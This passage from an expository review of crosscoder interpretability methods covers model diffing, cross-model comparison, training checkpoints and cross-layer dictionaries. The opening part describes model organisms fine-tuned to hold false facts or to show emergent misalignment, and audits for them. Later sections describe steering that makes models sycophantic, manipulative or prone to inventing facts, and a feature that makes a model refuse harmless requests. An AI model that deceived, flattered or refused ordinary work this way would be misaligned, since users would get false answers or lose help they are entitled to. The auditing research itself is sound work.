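The researchers tested the design on ten model organisms based on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Two had learned false facts from 40,000 synthetic documents. One learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F, and the other that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban, which they had rejected. A third played a game in which it hinted at the word "gold" without saying it. A fourth had learned to like cats from training on number sequences, an effect known as subliminal learning. The other six showed emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad advice makes a model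 behave badly in unrelated situations. Other research groups had made these six by training a Llama and a Qwen model on each of three topics: risky investments, bad medical advice and extreme sports.

For each organism, they ranked the non-shared features by relative decoder norm and took the three most specific to the fine-tuned model. They steered with each feature on open questions such as "What's on your mind?" and read the texts that activated it most. They counted an organism as found if at least one feature passed both checks.

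The false-fact features gave the clearest results. Steering with the cake feature made the fine-tuned model mention oven temperatures when answering unrelated questions. It also made the base model agree that professional bakers recommend 450°F, which it normally denies. For emergent misalignment, one feature increased harmful advice and another increased refusals, even of harmless requests. The harmful-advice feature also produced misaligned answers in the base model, so fine-tuning probably made an existing direction more active instead of creating a new one.

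Other cases were less clear. Steering never made the "gold" model say its word, but it did produce riddles and hints. The word also appeared in the texts that most activated one of the features. The cat feature had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated questions. When asked directly about its favourite animal, the steered base model expressed affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats.

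*Delta-Crosscoder* reports the same test on crosscoders with designated shared features and on plain BatchTopK crosscoders with 200 or 400 active features. The table shows which organisms each method found, according to the paper's descriptions, alongside its stated totals.

| Model organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
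| Misaligned Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Misaligned Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Gold" game (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Liking for cats (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kansas vote (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cake baking (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the rows | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Total stated in the paper | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

BatchTopK with 200 active features has five successes in the paper's description but four in its count. Delta-Crosscoder is ahead either way, but its lead over designated shared features comes from only four organisms, and three of those are the same Llama model trained on different kinds of bad advice. If something about that model makes it hard for the other methods, those three cases provide little more evidence than one would.

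#### How strong the evidence is

*Delta-Crosscoder* reports a false-positive rate of 0% for its own method, 40% for designated shared features and 60% for BatchTopK. These are the percentages of organisms for which a method found no working feature. Most researchers would call such cases misses, or false negatives. A false positive is usually a feature that the method flags although it is unrelated to the fine-tuned behaviour, and Delta-Crosscoder did produce some. For most organisms, only the first of the three candidates affected behaviour, and the other two had no systematic effect. This is a small practical problem, because two useless candidates are easy to discard.

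The researchers also ran a null test by comparing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an identical copy of itself. All the non-shared features had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and steering with any of them had no meaningful effect. This shows that the extra loss does not create differences where there are none. The test is easy to pass, though, because identical models produce identical activations, so the difference to be predicted is zero on every token. A harder test would compare a model with a version fine-tuned on harmless text. The activations would differ slightly almost everywhere, and the method would have to avoid presenting those differences as important.

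By default, the training text included an organism's own fine-tuning data whenever that was available, which it often would not be for an auditor looking for an unknown flaw. The researchers repeated the training without this data for emergent misalignment and for the Kansas vote, and report that the method still found the relevant features. But they also report that, in the Kansas case, subtracting the feature suppressed the false claim only when the training text included the fine-tuning data. They did not repeat the training this way for the other eight organisms.

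The same experiment raises a question about how model-specific these features are. The paper gives the most extreme relative norm as 52.5, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1, and describes it as comparable to the values with fine-tuning data. If it is a percentage, the norm is 0.525. That is outside the range of the null test, but every cut-off described earlier would class the feature as shared. Delta-Crosscoder would then be finding features that the two models use to slightly different degrees, by ranking them, and a researcher who applied the usual cut-offs to its output would find nothing. (The paper also defines the norm as the base model's share but treats high values as specific to the fine-tuned model, so one of the two must be the wrong way round.)

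The design does not seem to harm reconstruction much, as the variance it explained was usually within one or two percentage points of the other crosscoders. The share of dead features varied more. For the misaligned Llama models it was 8 to 9%, about half the share in the plain BatchTopK crosscoder with the same base budget. For the model that liked cats it was 64%, compared with 8% for BatchTopK and 10% for designated shared features. Steering also worked least well on that model.

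The dictionaries were small, with 10,240 to 20,480 entries. When the researchers trained one with about 114,000, they found roughly six related features, each connected with a different harmful behaviour, instead of the earlier one or two. The method still found the change, but a researcher who looked only at the top three features would have seen about half of it.

The researchers compared Delta-Crosscoder with one method that uses no dictionary, the Activation Difference Lens, and found similar performance except on subliminal learning, where the lens did better. They cite the DFC and say that it does not solve the problem in practice, but they did not test it. The DFC's test used artificial data and models of different architectures, so the two designs have not yet been tested on the same task.

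## Comparing unlike models and successive stages of training

Most crosscoder studies compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, but developers often release models that aren't built from an earlier one. A crosscoder can in principle compare such models too. It can also take in more than two sets of activations, so researchers have used it to follow one model through training and to compare fine-tuning methods.

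### Matching tokens and layers

A crosscoder needs matching pairs of activations, but models from different developers usually have different tokenizers, so their tokens don't line up. One tokenizer may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken match the tokens as follows:

1. Skip whitespace and special tokens in both models.
2. Compare the next token from each model, and pair their activations if the text is the same.
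3. If the text differs, add a token to whichever side has the shorter text and compare again. Here "198" grows to "198" plus "9", which matches "1989".
4. Pair the activations at the last token of each matching stretch, in this case "1989" in one model and "9" in the other.

The last token is the natural choice because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The activation at "9" can therefore contain information about "198", but not the other way round.

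In a test on 1,000 texts, the procedure aligned 99.2% of them for the pair Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 99.1% for the pair GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Most failures were conversations containing unusual characters, such as emoji or curly quotation marks. These figures count whole texts, so they don't measure how many tokens the procedure skipped. Skipping special tokens would probably make the crosscoder miss many features that are active mostly on the chat template.

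The researchers also have to choose a layer in each model. For the second pair, Jiralerspong and Bricken used layer 16 of the DeepSeek model and layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B, which they describe only as middle layers. The models have 36 and 24 layers, so these layers are 44% and 50% of the way through. Their activations have 4,096 and 2,880 entries, which the crosscoder can handle because its decoder vectors can be a different size for each model.

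Relative depth is only a rough guide to which layers correspond. If a concept appears by the chosen layer in one model but two layers after the chosen layer in the other, it will look specific to the first model. Repeating the comparison with nearby layers would expose such cases.

### Checking that shared features match

Comparing the directions of a feature's two decoder vectors is uninformative for separately trained models. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead tested whether the shared features could translate steering vectors from Llama to Qwen. Without using a crosscoder, they first obtained three vectors that make Llama evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination (stating invented facts).

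For each vector, they selected the ten shared features whose Llama decoder vectors pointed most nearly the same way. They then averaged the Qwen decoder vectors of those ten features, using each feature's cosine similarity to the original vector as its weight wᵢ:

vᴮ = Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢᴮ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Each translated vector was rescaled to the length of the original Llama vector and added to Qwen's activations. The three translated vectors made Qwen flatter the user, give manipulative answers and invent Nobel Prize winners, much as the originals had done with Llama. No single feature could have produced these effects, since the highest cosine similarity between any of the three vectors and any feature was 0.38.

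The hallucination result is the most convincing, because the ten features chosen for it mostly represent formal, corporate or structured writing, which has no obvious connection with inventing facts. The features chosen for the evil vector represent things like torture and manipulation, and adding those would probably make any model sound sinister. The evidence consists of sample answers, not scores, but it suggests that many shared features correspond across the two models.

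### Political and copyright features

The main comparison used the DFC, which reserves part of its dictionary for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken call one of the Qwen-only features "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, but it answered more truthfully when the researchers subtracted the feature's decoder vector and produced government propaganda when they added it. Narrower features covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's loans to developing countries.

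One feature found on the Llama side was for American exceptionalism. Adding it made Llama produce emphatic claims that the United States is superior, while subtracting it had no clear effect.

Each of these two features was tested on 30 prompts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for political alignment and for coherence. Steering with a feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. It also produced statements about China or the United States when the prompt concerned a different country, so the features don't just represent general propaganda or national pride.

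In the second pair, a feature specific to GPT-OSS-20B controls refusals on copyright grounds. When the researchers subtracted the feature, the model tried to write out song lyrics that it would normally withhold, although it mostly made them up. It refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich when they added the feature. This is the best evidence that the method can reveal unexpected differences, because the researchers hadn't known about this behaviour, whereas earlier work on censorship had led them to expect the political features.

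The DeepSeek model also had a CCP alignment feature. DeepSeek made this model by training the base version of Qwen3-8B on the output of a larger DeepSeek model, so the feature may have come from Qwen, which makes the replication weaker. Anthropic notes that the method can't show whether the developer chose such behaviour deliberately or whether it was a side effect of the training data.

#### What varied between runs

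Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the Llama–Qwen comparison with different random seeds and with smaller reserved sections. The table shows which features they found in each run.

| Feature | Standard crosscoder | DFC, 1% per model | DFC, 3% per model | DFC, 5% per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 seeds |
| American exceptionalism | no | yes | yes | 2 of 3 seeds |
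| Chinese lending | no | no | yes | 2 of 3 seeds |
| Hong Kong | no | no | no | 2 of 3 seeds |
| Taiwan | no | no | no | 2 of 3 seeds |
| Falun Gong | no | no | no | 1 of 3 seeds |

Anthropic reports that the CCP feature reappeared in all five DFC runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. The five runs cover three seeds and two other dictionary layouts, so they aren't five repeats of the same experiment. The match between runs is also loose. Claude described the CCP feature from one run as covering the communist governments of China and North Korea, and the one from another as covering authoritarian governments more broadly.

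The standard crosscoder's version of the CCP feature ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so anyone inspecting only the 500 most extreme features would have missed it. This is limited evidence that the DFC is better at finding such features, because the comparison used only one training run of the standard crosscoder and the DFC's results changed with the seed.

### The exclusivity score

Nobody has a list of the true differences between Llama and Qwen, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score to check their labels. It measures whether a feature's effect can be transferred to the other model without using the crosscoder.

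1. Train a simple map, consisting of a matrix and a constant, that converts one model's activations into the other's. This technique is known as model stitching.
2. Apply the map to the feature's decoder vector.
3. Steer the first model with the original vector and the second with the translated one. Use open prompts such as "What's on your mind?" and a range of strengths.
4. Ask Claude to rate the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

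A feature scores 1 if both models change in the same way and 5 if the effects have nothing in common. For example, one feature scored 1 because it made both models fixate on the word "problem".

The researchers sampled 500 features from each group and removed those that were dead, hard to describe or without a clear steering effect. Scores for the DFC's exclusive features were concentrated towards 5. The standard crosscoder's exclusive features fell into two clusters, one near 1, which made many of those labels doubtful. Shared features scored about the same under both designs. The political features described above all scored 5.

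However, a score of 5 doesn't show that the second model lacks the concept. One feature with this score made Llama talk about floating islands. The translated vector only made Qwen repeat phrases like "the user is the user", but Qwen can surely represent islands too. Other features with the top score concern hiking trails, winter weather, leap years and the web framework Django.

The map may be part of the problem. Its constant term makes sense when converting a whole activation, but the published formula also adds it to decoder vectors, which are directions and shouldn't be shifted. That would shift every translated vector in the same direction. In three of the five published examples, Qwen did drift into repetitive phrases about "the user", regardless of what the feature was supposed to represent.

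### Most exclusive features mark no meaningful difference

Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most of the features labelled model-exclusive do not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. The table shows how they narrowed down the candidates from the 5% DFC.

| | Qwen-only | Llama-only |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved features | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Not dead | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Also interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
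| Flagged by Claude for a closer look | 251 | 351 |

Even the flagged features mostly concern subjects that any chat model has to handle, such as violence, hacking and sexual content. Several come in near-duplicate pairs. For example, each model has an "exclusive" feature for text about exploiting software vulnerabilities, and both models refuse requests on that subject in similar ways. The researchers suggest that the two models may produce the same safety behaviour through different internal mechanisms. The DFC's design also allows one shared concept to be duplicated as an "exclusive" feature in each model, which could explain some of the pairs.

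The researchers found no such matches for the political features, with no Llama-only feature for Chinese government narratives and no Qwen-only feature for American exceptionalism. Even so, they claim only that Qwen has a direction with no linear counterpart in Llama.

They recommend using the crosscoder as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests. The screen depends heavily on the instructions given to Claude, which were to judge whether a feature related to harmful or concerning content, so Claude would not have flagged a difference in, say, how the models explain mathematics.

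### A mixture-of-experts model and a dense one

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compares a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model that uses the same number of parameters per token. The crosscoder used activations from the third layer of each model and explained about 87% of the variance. However, the relative norms didn't form the three clear clusters found in comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version.

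The variance explained measures how well the features reconstruct the activations, not whether they divide neatly into shared and model-specific ones. Without clear gaps between groups, the counts of model-specific features depend on where the researchers put the cut-offs. Their cut-offs were so loose that a feature could count as "dense-only" even if its decoder vector for the other model was up to 60% as long as its vector for the dense model. They didn't examine what the features mean, and they name this as the next step.

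The researchers first tried a standard crosscoder, which produced many "shared" features whose two decoder vectors had a cosine similarity near zero. They took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models share. But if two models have unrelated coordinates, the decoder vectors for a truly shared concept would be expected to have near-zero similarity.

The revised crosscoder gives some shared features a single decoder vector for both models. That is a reasonable constraint for a model and its fine-tuned version, but an awkward one here. Suppose a concept points along (2, 0) in model A and (0, 2) in model B. A tied feature can supply only one direction, such as (1, 1), for both. A second feature could then correct it by adding (1, −1) in A and (−1, 1) in B:

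A: (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0)

B: (1, 1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 2)

The second feature has decoder vectors of equal length that point in exactly opposite directions. This may explain why the study found untied "shared" features with a similarity close to −1, although nobody has tested this explanation.

### One dictionary over many checkpoints

During training, developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints. A crosscoder can treat each checkpoint as a separate model, with one shared set of feature strengths and a separate decoder for each checkpoint. The lengths of a feature's decoder vectors show when its direction became useful for reconstructing the activations. If the lengths are 0 at step 0, 0.1 at step 512, 0.6 at step 1,000 and 1 at step 5,000, the feature mostly formed between steps 512 and 5,000.

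Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, two small open models with 154 public checkpoints each. They used 32 checkpoints. These included all 20 from before step 10,000 of 143,000, because features change fastest early in training.

Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the randomly initialised model, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and peaked at various later points. Most of this second group lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Features' decoder vectors also changed direction sharply at about step 1,000, so that a feature's vectors from before and after that step were nearly at right angles.

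In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token arose around training steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has already seen in the text, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits earlier evidence that induction depends on information about previous tokens. In a random sample of 100 features from Pythia-160M, those that Claude rated as more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

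Ge and colleagues also linked features to the grammatical task of choosing the verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns formed earlier in training than features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Removing a few dozen of the most important features was enough to disrupt the model's performance, so these features did affect its predictions on this task.

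The dates are approximate. Pythia's checkpoints around the turning point are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so the method can't place an event more precisely than the gaps between them. The sparsity rule may also suppress a feature while its contribution is still small, which would make the feature seem to appear later than it does.

### Following the output weights

A later study, *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), fitted the crosscoder to a model's weights instead of its activations. It used the unembedding matrix, or readout, which converts the final activation into a score for each possible next token. The matrix has one row per vocabulary token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the activation. The crosscoder rebuilds each row at every checkpoint from a small set of features, so fitting it requires no text.

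Dictionaries fitted to 32 checkpoints of three Pythia models and of OLMo-2-7B, another open model, explained between 81% and 92% of the variance. In all three Pythia models, the readout reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600 (0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training). This overlaps with the turning point Ge and colleagues found in the middle layers. OLMo's readout changed most at 1% to 3% of its main training phase, but the peak wasn't clearly distinguishable from chance.

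A feature's apparent history during training can depend on which checkpoints a researcher includes. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed. When He and colleagues fitted a dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share fell to 0.02%.

The study also shows why a model's outputs are a poor guide to when it learned something. At step 512, a simple classifier trained on Pythia-6.9B's final activations could identify almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. But the model still chose between singular and plural verb forms no better than chance, because its readout couldn't yet use the information.

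To test whether the readout's learning speed affects when features peak, the researchers trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate. The typical feature peaked at step 128 at a quarter of the normal rate, at step 64 at the normal rate, and at step 32 at four times the normal rate. The faster readout also closed the gap between activations and outputs sooner, but the final losses were nearly the same. The researchers trained each model only once.

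### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

One form of supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model on worked solutions from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is right. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained the same base models with each method on identical mathematical data. The table gives some of their scores on a mathematics test (MATH500) and a test of everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA).

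| | Base | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, everyday knowledge | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, everyday knowledge | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |

Both methods improved mathematics, but supervised fine-tuning made the larger model much worse at the unrelated test. To find out why, the researchers trained a crosscoder on each fine-tuned model and its base. In every case, the two models shared most features. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features with a relative norm above 0.8 and some close to 0, while reinforcement learning produced few at either extreme.

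The researchers then trained one crosscoder on all three models to compare the two fine-tuned versions directly. Each feature gets a score for each model, equal to that model's share of the feature's total decoder length. A feature that all three models use equally scores one third for each, and a score near 1 marks a feature as specific to that model. Supervised fine-tuning again produced far more model-specific features. The researchers found consistent patterns in a Llama model.

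These crosscoders used the L1 penalty, which tends to create false labels. The number of specific features is therefore unreliable, but the contrast between the methods is more credible because both used the same penalty.

The researchers also compared successive checkpoints by training a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint paired with the base model. Among the 50 most model-specific features, many persisted from checkpoint to checkpoint under supervised fine-tuning, but almost none did under reinforcement learning until near the end. They conclude that reinforcement learning keeps reorganising the model's features. But they also warn that features with the same number in separately trained crosscoders need not correspond. When a training method changes the model little, a ranking of the most specific features may also be mostly noise. A single dictionary trained on all the checkpoints,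 like the one used for Pythia, would be a better test.

#### Features linked to generalisation

Shi and colleagues next looked for features that help the reinforcement-trained models on subjects outside mathematics. They took questions from five tests of general knowledge, selecting those that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right. For each feature, they measured how much more active it was in the trained model at the last token of the question. They kept only the features that stood out on all five tests, 50 for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

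Setting these features to zero in the trained models lowered accuracy on the selected questions by 14 to 46 percentage points. Forcing them to a high value in the base models raised accuracy by 12.5 to 55.6 points. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the base models already had the necessary knowledge and that reinforcement learning strengthened a small set of features that bring it into use.

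These effects are hard to judge because of how the questions were selected. The trained model starts at 100% on them and the base model at 0%, so almost any disturbance would move the two scores in the expected directions. If a disturbance merely made the base model guess, its accuracy on four-option questions would rise to about 25%. Six of the ten gains were 33 points or more, which guessing doesn't explain, but the other four were not clearly above what guessing would produce. Applying the same treatment to randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect is specific to the identified features.

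### Preference tuning

Developers also train models on human or automated judgments of which answers are better. One such method, SimPO, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used a BatchTopK crosscoder with 114,688 features at layer 20 to compare Google's chat model Gemma-2-9b-it with a version trained further with SimPO.

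A direct comparison of the chat model and the SimPO version found no features specific to either. The researchers therefore trained one crosscoder on the base model and the chat model, and another on the base model and the SimPO version. Using latent scaling, they identified 113 features specific to the chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO version. They then asked Claude to sort these features into categories and compared the share in each category between the two models.

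SimPO reportedly increased the share of safety features by 32.8%, linguistic features by 43.8% and instruction-following features by 151.7%, and reduced the share of features for managing hallucinations by 68.5%. These percentages rest on very few features. The safety shares correspond to 18 of 112 features for the chat model and 19 of 89 for the SimPO version, and the linguistic increase corresponds to a rise from 7 features to 8. Since the two lists come from separately trained crosscoders, chance could easily account for a difference of one feature. The direct comparison is more informative, and it suggests that SimPO mostly adjusts what the chat model already has.

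*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) covers six alignment methods. PPO and GRPO use reinforcement learning on answers the model generates. DPO, SimPO and ORPO train directly on pairs of answers, and KTO trains on single answers marked as good or bad. The researchers applied each method to three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and SmolLM families.

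They first trained a classifier at each layer to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. They then averaged the activations of three neighbouring layers around the one where the classifier worked best, and trained a crosscoder on the last token of each prompt. They sorted the features by relative norm and by the angle between the decoder vectors.

Most features remained shared under every method. PPO and SimPO changed little, which agrees with the direct comparison on Gemma. KTO and GRPO made preferred and rejected answers easier to tell apart. DPO and ORPO made them harder to tell apart in the Llama and Qwen models, and the crosscoder results suggest different reasons. DPO rotated many shared features, whereas ORPO weakened them.

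The researchers attribute the damage to training directly on the difference between two answers' probabilities. That explanation is doubtful, because SimPO also trains on pairs of answers, from the same dataset as DPO, and did not have the same effect. The ORPO result may not show the method at its best. Llama's average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell from 6.33 to 2.12 after ORPO, so the features may have weakened simply because the model as a whole was broken.

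After DPO, Llama scored 6.45 on the same test, slightly higher than before, even though the classifier had more trouble separating good answers from bad ones. A less orderly internal representation therefore doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. The study didn't steer with the crosscoder features or remove them, so it can't show whether the rotated features affect what the model writes.

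## Crosscoders that span several layers, and how features change with depth

A crosscoder can also compare layers of a single model. Researchers use this to follow a concept through the network, and their results help explain why a dictionary trained at one layer works poorly at another.

### Why a dictionary does not carry over to another layer

An SAE's weights fit the activations at the site where it was trained. Suppose a concept points along (1, 0) after layer 13 and along (0.6, 0.8) after layer 20. The SAE for layer 13 has a feature for this concept, with encoder vector (1, 0) and an offset of −2. If the concept has strength 3, the activation after layer 13 is (3, 0) and the feature's strength is 3 − 2 = 1. After layer 20 the activation is (1.8, 2.4), so the encoder computes 1.8 − 2 = −0.2 and the feature is off. A researcher who used this SAE at layer 20 would conclude that the concept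 had disappeared, although its strength is still 3.

Residual stream activations also grow longer with depth, as Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. This growth can switch on features that should be off.

Later layers also represent different things. According to *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), features in early layers often concern the form of a word, such as its first letters, while later ones are more abstract and guide the model's behaviour. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) measured how many features persist from one layer to the next in GPT-2 small, using a separate SAE for each layer. They counted a feature as passed on if its activity correlated at 0.95 or higher with that of a feature in the next layer.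 By this measure, a feature for panic persisted through six layers in a row, but more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and in later layers about 80% did. Some new features seemed to combine earlier ones. For example, a feature for Estonia was active almost only when two features in the previous layer were both active, one for Baltic countries and one for certain place names.

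The true turnover is probably lower, because even two SAEs trained on the same layer learn many features that don't match. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing features in the next SAE's reconstruction error and found no sign of them, but that SAE could have split the same information among other features.

Neighbouring layers can be similar enough to share a dictionary. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, in *Group-SAE*, save computation by training one SAE for each group of similar adjacent layers. Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE on all layers, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. A typical feature was active at several layers over many tokens, but on any one token it was usually active at only one layer, which varied from token to token.

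This may be partly because this SAE gives each feature a single direction, so it needs several features to follow a concept whose direction changes with depth. The researchers tried to correct for this by first translating every layer's activations into the last layer's coordinates, but the overall pattern remained.

### One dictionary for eighteen layers

A cross-layer crosscoder works like a crosscoder for two models, with layers in place of models. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer, so its direction can change from layer to layer.

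Lindsey and colleagues wanted such a dictionary for two reasons. One is that a model may build a concept jointly in several layers, which they call cross-layer superposition. Every layer adds its output to the same running sum, so two successive MLPs can each contribute part of a feature, almost as if they ran in parallel. An SAE at one layer would then capture only part of the process.

The other reason is that separate SAEs duplicate features that persist across layers. In one example, two features are present at five successive layers, and the model combines them into a third that is present at the last three. Separate SAEs would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, while an ideal crosscoder would need three.

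"Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing" compared one crosscoder trained on the residual stream at all layers of an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. It rescaled each layer's activations so that all layers counted about equally.

#### Fewer features, but more computation

With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the SAEs, so the layers evidently have a lot of structure in common. But each crosscoder feature has an encoder and a decoder vector for each of the 18 layers, so training a crosscoder with 100,000 features takes as much computation as training 18 SAEs with 100,000 features each, or 1.8 million features in total. In large training runs, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

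That loss counts a feature's decoder length at every layer, so it measures how sparsely the features describe each layer. The crosscoder has a much clearer advantage if the aim is a short description of the whole model. A concept that persists through all 18 layers counts as 18 active SAE features but only one active crosscoder feature. A researcher could try to group the duplicate SAE features after training, but would again face the problem of matching features between separately trained dictionaries.

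#### Features fade gradually and change direction

Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder lengths of 50 randomly chosen features across the 18 layers. Most features peaked at one layer and were weaker before and after it. Some faded abruptly, but many faded gradually and had substantial decoder lengths across most or even all layers.

A gradual rise in decoder length would fit cross-layer superposition, but the researchers point out that one layer could also create a feature and the next could amplify it. Averaging over tokens could also produce the rise. A crosscoder feature has one strength per token, so its contributions to the layers keep the same proportions on every token. If a concept forms at layer 6 on half of the tokens and at layer 10 on the other half, the best decoder length for layers 6 to 9 is half the final length. The plot would show a gradual rise even though the concept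 formed suddenly each time. Lawson and colleagues had considered and rejected a design like the crosscoder, partly because using a single set of strengths for all layers makes it hard to see how information moves between them.

The decoder vectors also changed direction with depth, which the researchers call feature drift. Most directions were far more stable than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially even between layers where the feature remained strong. One feature persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. The layers must be doing more than leaving features in the residual stream, because that would have kept each feature's direction the same.

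Drift doesn't prove that the original direction has disappeared, though. A feature's decoder vector includes any information that tends to be present when the feature is active. If later layers add information about Paris whenever a text mentions the Eiffel Tower, the decoder vectors of an Eiffel Tower feature will turn towards the Paris direction at those layers, even if the original direction is still there.

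#### Which layers determine a feature's strength

Decoder lengths show where a feature contributes to the reconstruction, but not which layers' activations make it active. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) measured this in crosscoders spanning eight middle layers of each of four small models. They set each layer's activation to zero in turn in the crosscoder's input and measured how much each feature's strength changed. Dividing the sum of a feature's eight changes by the largest gives a score from 1, if only one layer matters, to 8, if all matter equally.

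For Pythia-410M, the average score was about 2, while the same calculation applied to the decoder lengths gave more than 7. The researchers conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to learn cross-layer features, but this measurement doesn't support so strong a conclusion. If a concept persists through all eight layers, the encoder can detect it at any one of them without using the rest. An encoder restricted to one layer would always score 1, even if every feature persisted to the end of the model.

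Their other results are worse for crosscoders. On Gemma 2 2B, the crosscoder explained 78% of the variance, while the separate SAEs explained 87%. The researchers also tested how well single features could identify categories such as a text's topic or language. On three of the four models, the crosscoder's average score was 47 to 51 out of 100, while the SAEs scored about 65. On GPT-2 small, the crosscoder was slightly ahead. But the crosscoder and each SAE seem to have had the same number of features, in which case the eight SAEs had eight times as many in total.

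Demou and colleagues propose two changes. The first builds every feature's encoder and decoder vectors from a shared set of components, so that its weights at different layers are no longer independent. The second hides randomly chosen layers from the encoder during training but still requires the crosscoder to reconstruct them, which encourages features to draw on several layers. With the first change alone, the classification scores rose to between 74 and 82, but the dependence score for Pythia-410M stayed near 2. Adding the second change roughly doubled the dependence score and lowered the classification scores to between 68 and 74. The improvement in classification therefore does not seem to come from drawing on more layers.

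*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that reconstruction quality fell with depth in every crosscoder trained for that study. A concept may therefore seem to fade in late layers because the crosscoder reconstructs it less well there.

### What the encoder may read and the decoder may write

In the 18-layer crosscoder, the strength of a feature that helps reconstruct layer 3 can depend on layer 16. This is acceptable for describing which concepts the layers share, but not for explaining how the model computes something, because layer 16 cannot influence layer 3. Lindsey and colleagues therefore distinguish three designs.

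| | Encoder reads | Decoder writes | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acausal | all the layers covered | all the layers covered | describing and comparing layers or models |
| Weakly causal | one layer | that layer and later ones | tracing how features affect later features |
| Strictly causal | one site | only sites computed after it | replacing part of the model's computation with features |

The meaning of "causal" varies somewhat. Barez and colleagues use it for any crosscoder that reads only from the current layer or earlier ones, so under their definition an encoder can read several layers.

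#### Weakly causal crosscoders

A weakly causal crosscoder can shorten an explanation of the model's computation. Suppose a feature read at layer 10 is active because of a concept present since layer 1. With separate SAEs, a researcher must trace the concept back through a different feature at each layer in between. In a weakly causal crosscoder, one feature read at layer 1 also writes to layer 10, so the researcher can connect it directly to the layer 10 feature. This shortcut may hide real steps, since the model may have had to maintain or rebuild the concept along the way.

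The weakly causal crosscoder needed three to four times as many features as the acausal crosscoder to perform equally well. One likely reason is that a weakly causal feature cannot contribute to layers before the one it reads, so a concept that forms gradually may need several features.

Each weakly causal feature has fewer vectors than an acausal one, however. In an 18-layer model, an acausal feature has 18 encoder and 18 decoder vectors, or 36 in all. A weakly causal feature has one encoder vector and, if the features are spread evenly over the layers, an average of 9.5 decoder vectors, or 10.5 in all. This is about 3.4 times fewer, which roughly offsets the larger number of features the design needs. In the experiments, the weakly causal design needed slightly less computation than the acausal one for the same loss, and slightly more than separate SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues think that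 a more efficient implementation, which skips inactive features in the decoder, might reduce its computation below that of the SAEs.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses the weakly causal design for the crosscoders Google released for its Gemma 3 models, so that no feature can use a later layer to encode an earlier one.

#### Strictly causal crosscoders

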